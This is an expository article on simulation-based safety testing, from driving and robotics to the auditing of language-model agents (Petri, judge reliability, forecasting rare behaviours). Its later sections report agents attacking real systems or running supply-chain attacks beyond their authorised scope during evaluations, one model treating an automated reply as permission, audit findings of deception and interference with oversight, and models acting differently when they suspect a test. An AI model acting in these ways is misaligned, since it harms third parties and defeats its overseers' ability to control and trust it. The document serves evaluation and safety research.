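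In the vehicle-detection task, using the synthetic images raised the share of failures that the model recognised from 18% to 49%, and the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14% to 24%. Dropping the preference for unfamiliar scenarios raised the share of tests that revealed a failure to 30% or more, but the failures were more alike. The correlation between results from the easier-to-run system and the model's predictions was about 0.5 in this task, but only about 0.15 in the failure regions of the driving task, where the easier-to-run system helped little.

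The benefit therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts the real system's behavior in the scenarios that matter. A simulator whose results correlate well with the real system's in ordinary traffic may correlate poorly near failures, and a tester can discover this only by running some of the near-failure scenarios on the real system.

### Video models as simulators

An ordinary simulator for a robot that handles household objects requires engineers to build a physical model of every object. A learned video simulator instead predicts what the robot's cameras will record if the robot makes a given movement. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movement, and the process repeats.

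Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested how far simulated results hold in the world using Veo 2, a video generator that they trained further on recordings of robots. The model generates the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras together, because any one camera misses part of the scene. They compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for the robot.

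In 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates were strongly correlated with the real ones but lower. A developer could therefore use the simulator to help choose between versions, but not to reliably estimate how often the robot would succeed.

The researchers then changed the scenes with an image editor and built the edited scenes in reality as closely as they could. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that adding a toy to the table would matter least and asking for an unfamiliar object would matter most, with changing the background in between. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because it covers only a few types of change. Across five policies, predictions were best for new backgrounds and added toys. With unfamiliar objects,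 every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The robot also behaved unsafely in the simulator. In one scene, it was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour.

Contact with small objects remains difficult for the simulator. In one generated video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. This is a serious fault in a test of partial observability, because the policy may respond to an observation that no real camera would produce. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, which is too short to show that a policy forgets an object after 20 seconds. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an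 unsolved problem.

### Is an unvalidated simulator useful at all?

One objection is that failure probabilities are meaningless if nobody has compared the simulator with reality. The failure probability is a sum over all possible runs, so it depends on every part of the disturbance model and the physics. A tester can't tell from the number which part is wrong, or whether the errors cancel. More runs reduce only the sampling error, so the tester can end up with a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

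This objection is much weaker for failures found by a search, because engineers can check each one separately. They can reproduce the failure on a test track, feed recorded sensor data through the software, or look for the cause in the code. For example, the conflict in which three aircraft all stay level follows from ACAS X's coordination rules and doesn't depend on the details of the simulated flight. A spurious failure wastes some of the engineers' time, but it need not mislead them about the system's safety.

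There is no equivalent check for failures that the simulator doesn't produce. Parashar and colleagues show that some attempts to pick up a can succeed in the simulator that needs less compute but fail in the other one. A search that used only the first simulator would have counted these scenarios as safe. Some failures are also too dangerous to stage, such as the sequence in San Francisco in which one car threw a pedestrian in front of another.

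The objection is strongest when a tester reports a single failure probability as a fact about the road. A probability with stated assumptions can still be useful. The cart's failure probability of 0.028 is of little use to a buyer if nobody has studied hidden people. But the calculation also shows that the cart can tolerate at most one hidden person in 250, and engineers can test that in the field.

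### Safety cases and vehicle rules

Companies and regulators combine the different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each.

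For the cart, the main claim could be that it drives on at no more than 3% of crossings where a person is present. The calculated rate of 0.028 supports this claim for the assumed sensor. Recorded crossings would have to show that the real sensor's errors match the model, and track tests would have to show that the real cart stops when it brakes. If the recordings are missing, a reviewer can see that the argument contains no evidence about hidden people, however many simulated runs the maker has completed.

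The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises one of the two texts put to the vote, says manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that simulation tools must also meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

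GlobalAutoRegs records that, two weeks before the vote, a proposed amendment would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer could state, for instance, that its simulator treats sensor errors in successive frames as independent. UN working groups are also discussing virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open questions.

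The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026. The original text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), allows simulation as evidence for approval, but testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Some of these involve hidden objects. In one, the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle, and in another, a pedestrian who is at first out of view crosses a parking facility at 5 km/h.

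The regulation also requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions within its operational design domain, and that its perception is robust against sensor faults and bad weather. The physical tests are far too few to measure a small failure probability, but they are useful for checking the vehicle, and potentially the simulator's predictions, in situations the authority has chosen. The regulation defines an identification number for the software relevant to approval, which helps link the evidence to a particular version.

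The UN rules apply differently in the United States. Countries adopted the same rules under two international agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Its rules take effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley explains, so the US vote did not by itself require simulation evidence from American manufacturers.

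### Monitoring after deployment

A fleet in service makes far more real runs than any test programme can, and those runs can show that a prediction from simulation is wrong. If a simulator predicts one failure in a million crossings, a fleet should have about three failures in three million crossings. Ten would be strong evidence against the prediction. But relying on failures alone means waiting for people to get hurt, so manufacturers also need to monitor more frequent events, such as late detections and hard braking.

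A vehicle's own records can be misleading under partial observability. Suppose that 5% of people stay hidden from the cart throughout, and that the maker logs a person only when the cart detects her at least twice and brakes. About 14% of the logged crossings contain a miss, whereas independent errors at a detection rate of 0.9 would give 25%, so the sensor seems better than expected. An engineer who fits independent errors to the log would estimate a detection rate of about 0.95 per look and a failure probability of 0.008. The true failure probability is 0.058, and the estimate is too low because the log includes none of the hidden people.

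The maker needs information from outside the system under test, such as street cameras, witness reports or a sensor that the policy doesn't use. The EU regulation defines in-service monitoring to include data from other sources as well as the manufacturer's own. The UN rules require continuous monitoring and reporting, and a recorder for safety-relevant data. Such records let investigators reconstruct what the software had estimated, as they did after the crash in Tempe.

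Some monitors are designed to detect a failure before it happens. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that need no examples of failures and instead check for inconsistencies in a robot policy's behaviour over time and for signs that the task is not progressing. They suit a policy that becomes erratic when it encounters something unfamiliar. But a cart that drives steadily towards a hidden person behaves just as it would at an empty crossing, so a monitor that receives only the cart's observations and actions has nothing unusual to detect.

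## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model reads a request, writes a command or a message, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this process sometimes for hours. Developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, test such agents in simulation before release.

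### The same terms on a computer

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backups from a server. The agent can see the file names, but not whether one file is the only copy of a customer's records or whether the user has the authority to delete it. If two servers return the same text, the agent chooses its next action with the same probabilities on both. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) therefore models an agent as a POMDP with an adversary, in which the next action depends on the history of the run.

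| Term | Cart | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the braking rule | the language model |
| Rest of the system under test | sensor and memory | tools, stored notes and the software that connects them |
| Hidden state | whether a person is there | the contents of the machine, the user's intent, the permissions in force |
| Observation | the result of one look | a message or the output of a tool |
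| Disturbance | a miss or a false alarm | what the messages and tool outputs contain |
| Simulator | a list of probabilities | often another language model |

The terms also apply to language-model agents, but much of what the earlier methods need is missing. There is no agreed disturbance model, because nobody knows how probable each possible email, web page or request is. A tester can still find failures, but can't rank them by likelihood or add up their probabilities. Logs of past use can partly substitute for a disturbance model, but they only contain what people asked of an earlier agent.

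The specification is also harder to write for language-model agents. Two numbers are enough to define a near mid-air collision, but "stay within your authorised scope" means little until someone defines the scope. In July 2026, AISI tested whether agents could break into a simulated network, and it meant to authorise attacks only on that network. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause of the incident that followed.

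Adaptive stress testing relies on replaying runs exactly and with little computation. A language model normally picks its words at random, so the same history can lead to different actions, and many providers don't let a tester fix the random seed. A tester also can't return a live website to an earlier state.

### One model plays the world, another grades the result

Automated auditing replaces the missing simulator with a language model that improvises one. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that works as follows:

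1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create and the behaviour to look for.
2. A language model called the auditor writes the target model's instructions, invents tools for it and plays the user.
3. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else.
5. Another language model, the judge, picks out quotations from the transcript and then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.
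6. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The auditor is an adversary, and it can return to an earlier point much as the tree search returns to an earlier node. But the auditor has no log-probability term to steer it towards likely situations. The simulated machine also exists only as text, so a file has no contents until the target opens it and the auditor invents some, and a later tool result may contradict an earlier one.

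In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, so each target had 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores. The audits produced cases of deception, interference with oversight and help with misuse. In some runs, the target also reported supposed wrongdoing by its fictional employer to outsiders. When Anthropic changed the scenario so that the company was only releasing clean water into the ocean, some models still tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic concludes that the models were partly responding to narrative patterns. Such failures do occur in the simulation, but they may be weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an ordinary office.

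Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI.

### How often is the judge wrong?

In Anthropic's early experiments, the same judge scored each transcript twice, and the two scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 as a judge also gave OpenAI's models lower misbehaviour scores than other judges did.

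*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed check of judge scores against a human's. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts for how clearly the target stated that it was in a test. The average score of the two best judges differed from the human rating by 1.45 points on the ten-point scale, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was only 0.16 for an older model, GPT-5.4, using Petri's default method of scoring every dimension at once.

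Even these figures may make the judges look more reliable than they are. The researcher could read the judges' scores and reasons while rating, so the human ratings weren't independent. At least one judge had flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison doesn't show how often all the judges miss a case. The researchers did not check the scores for misbehaviour against human ratings.

When the behaviour is rare, even a small rate of false flags can greatly inflate the estimated failure rate. Suppose a target misbehaves in one transcript out of 1,000, and the judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 transcripts, it flags 9 real cases and about 100 false ones. A person can separate the two by reading the roughly 109 flagged transcripts, but a failure rate calculated from the flags alone would be about eleven times too high.

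The score also depends on the auditor's instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, running 20 audits for nearly every combination of models and instructions. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract.

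The targets were the same throughout, so these differences came from the auditor. A Petri score can help compare models under identical conditions, but it isn't a failure probability. Anthropic advises against reading the scores in absolute terms, since many of the seed instructions aren't designed to provoke the behaviour being scored.

### Forecasting a behaviour before it appears

A model may answer billions of requests a day, so a behaviour that never appears in a thousand test requests can still occur often in use. If the test requests are a random sample and none of them fails, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 requests.

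*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Like the miss distance in a driving test, this probability distinguishes a request that nearly succeeded from one that never came close, even if every sampled answer was harmless. If the behaviour is one specific answer, the tester can calculate its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. Otherwise, the tester has to sample many answers to each request.

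Let p be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, for large n, this score lies on a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved while n grew tenfold. On a straight line, it halves again with each further factor of ten:

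| One request in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

The tester would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to elicit a bad answer about one time in ten, although no request in the test came close to that rate. Many requests that each carry a small risk can also make a failure likely. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

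Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

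The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by splitting one large set of generated requests into a test part and a deployment part. After deployment, however, attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of requests, so nobody has checked whether the forecast line holds for billions.

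For misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, they used multiple-choice questions and varied the model's instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what an agent does with real tools. Estimating the elicitation probability for an hour-long task would also mean repeating the whole task many times.

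### Is this a test?

Whether the agent is being tested is a hidden variable with no counterpart in the earlier examples. An agent may infer from its observations that it is in a test, and then act differently from how it would in use. Early Petri transcripts contained plenty of clues. Some messages were dated before the end of the target's training data, and the simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users.

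The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose the cart recognised its test track in nine out of ten runs and always braked when it did. With a person present, it would fail in 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.0028 of the tests, but still in 0.028 of real crossings. Its chance of completing 106 test runs without a failure would rise from 5% to 74%.

Some agents state openly that they suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier AISI study in which this happened in 17 to 21% of audits for some models. They treat such statements as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. For a likely upper bound, they showed the target model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time:

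| Target model | Standard audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In the refined audits, the auditor drafted several versions of each step. One copy of the target criticised the drafts, and another chose the one most like real use. The refined audits were still far from 50%, and they drifted further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. The procedure also lets copies of the target partly influence the target's own test.

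Other remedies make the test setting more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that sends implausible steps back for rewriting, and revised the seed instructions. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the measured rate of test recognition by a median of 47%. But targets missed some opportunities to misbehave because they had become too inconspicuous, so a lower score could mean only that the target never faced the choice. A newer add-on runs the target inside software that real users work with, such as Claude Code. On coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this raised the share of audits chosen as more realistic from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

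The refined audits, which were more realistic, raised scores for worrying behaviour for three models and lowered the score for GPT-5.5. One scenario made Sonnet 4.6 the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the standard audit, the instructions stated this outright and the model refused nine times. In the refined version, which resembled an ordinary online shop, it searched for sellers and listed them, then stopped one message later. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits seldom created the extreme pressure under which it had often taken drastic action.

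These changes can't all be due to test recognition, since the refined audits also made harmful requests less obvious and introduced them more gradually. To isolate the effect of recognition, a tester would have to change the clues while keeping the request the same, which is hard when the request itself is what makes the test suspicious.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe an OpenAI method that takes the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. Models recognized these as tests about as often as they did real traffic. The sampled conversations also provide something like a disturbance model, although rare situations will be as rare in the sample as they are in use.

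### Tests that reached real systems

The opposite error is to treat real systems as part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

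The testers were wrong about a hidden state of their own set-up. The agent may have no way to correct such a mistake, because a real server and a well-made imitation can return the same text. A policy that attacks whatever it takes to be simulated will then also attack the real server. More realistic tests improve measurement but make this confusion more likely, so testers have to check separately that the test environment is isolated.

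The internet connection in AISI's July test was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers traced these actions to a few connected behaviours.

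Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a rate for agents in ordinary use, because all the runs concerned one task, with some safety filters off. Like the ACAS X failures that shared a starting situation, the 19 actions are not all independent findings.

### Two warnings before release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, which went on general release in September, as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. Before the release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions during a simulated security exercise. It counted the runs in which the agent completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it put malicious code into software that others use, on targets outside the exercise:

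| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Everything took place in simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Whether Astra has permission is a hidden state. The automated reply is equally likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds that Astra has permission.

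This result and OpenAI's own findings can both be correct, although they seem to contradict each other. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That simulation drew on everyday work, while AISI built its test around a known kind of failure. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the runs started from a situation that may be rare in use. AISI also counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to exceed instructions, so a less capable model could score lower because its attempts failed.

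Both results are limited because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. AISI calls this the main limitation of its result, since Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Still, the transcripts and the earlier incidents led AISI to conclude that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The other warning concerned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI suspended its launch because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. Suspending a launch requires less evidence than claiming a model is safe, because a few reproducible failures can justify holding the model back without any estimate of how often they would occur in use.

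OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In December, AISI published a test of whether a pre-release version could take over a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test measured ability, so it doesn't show how reliably the new version stays within its authorised scope.

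If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only for the network as AISI built it. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models had no internet access this time, so the error affected only the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network during the test.
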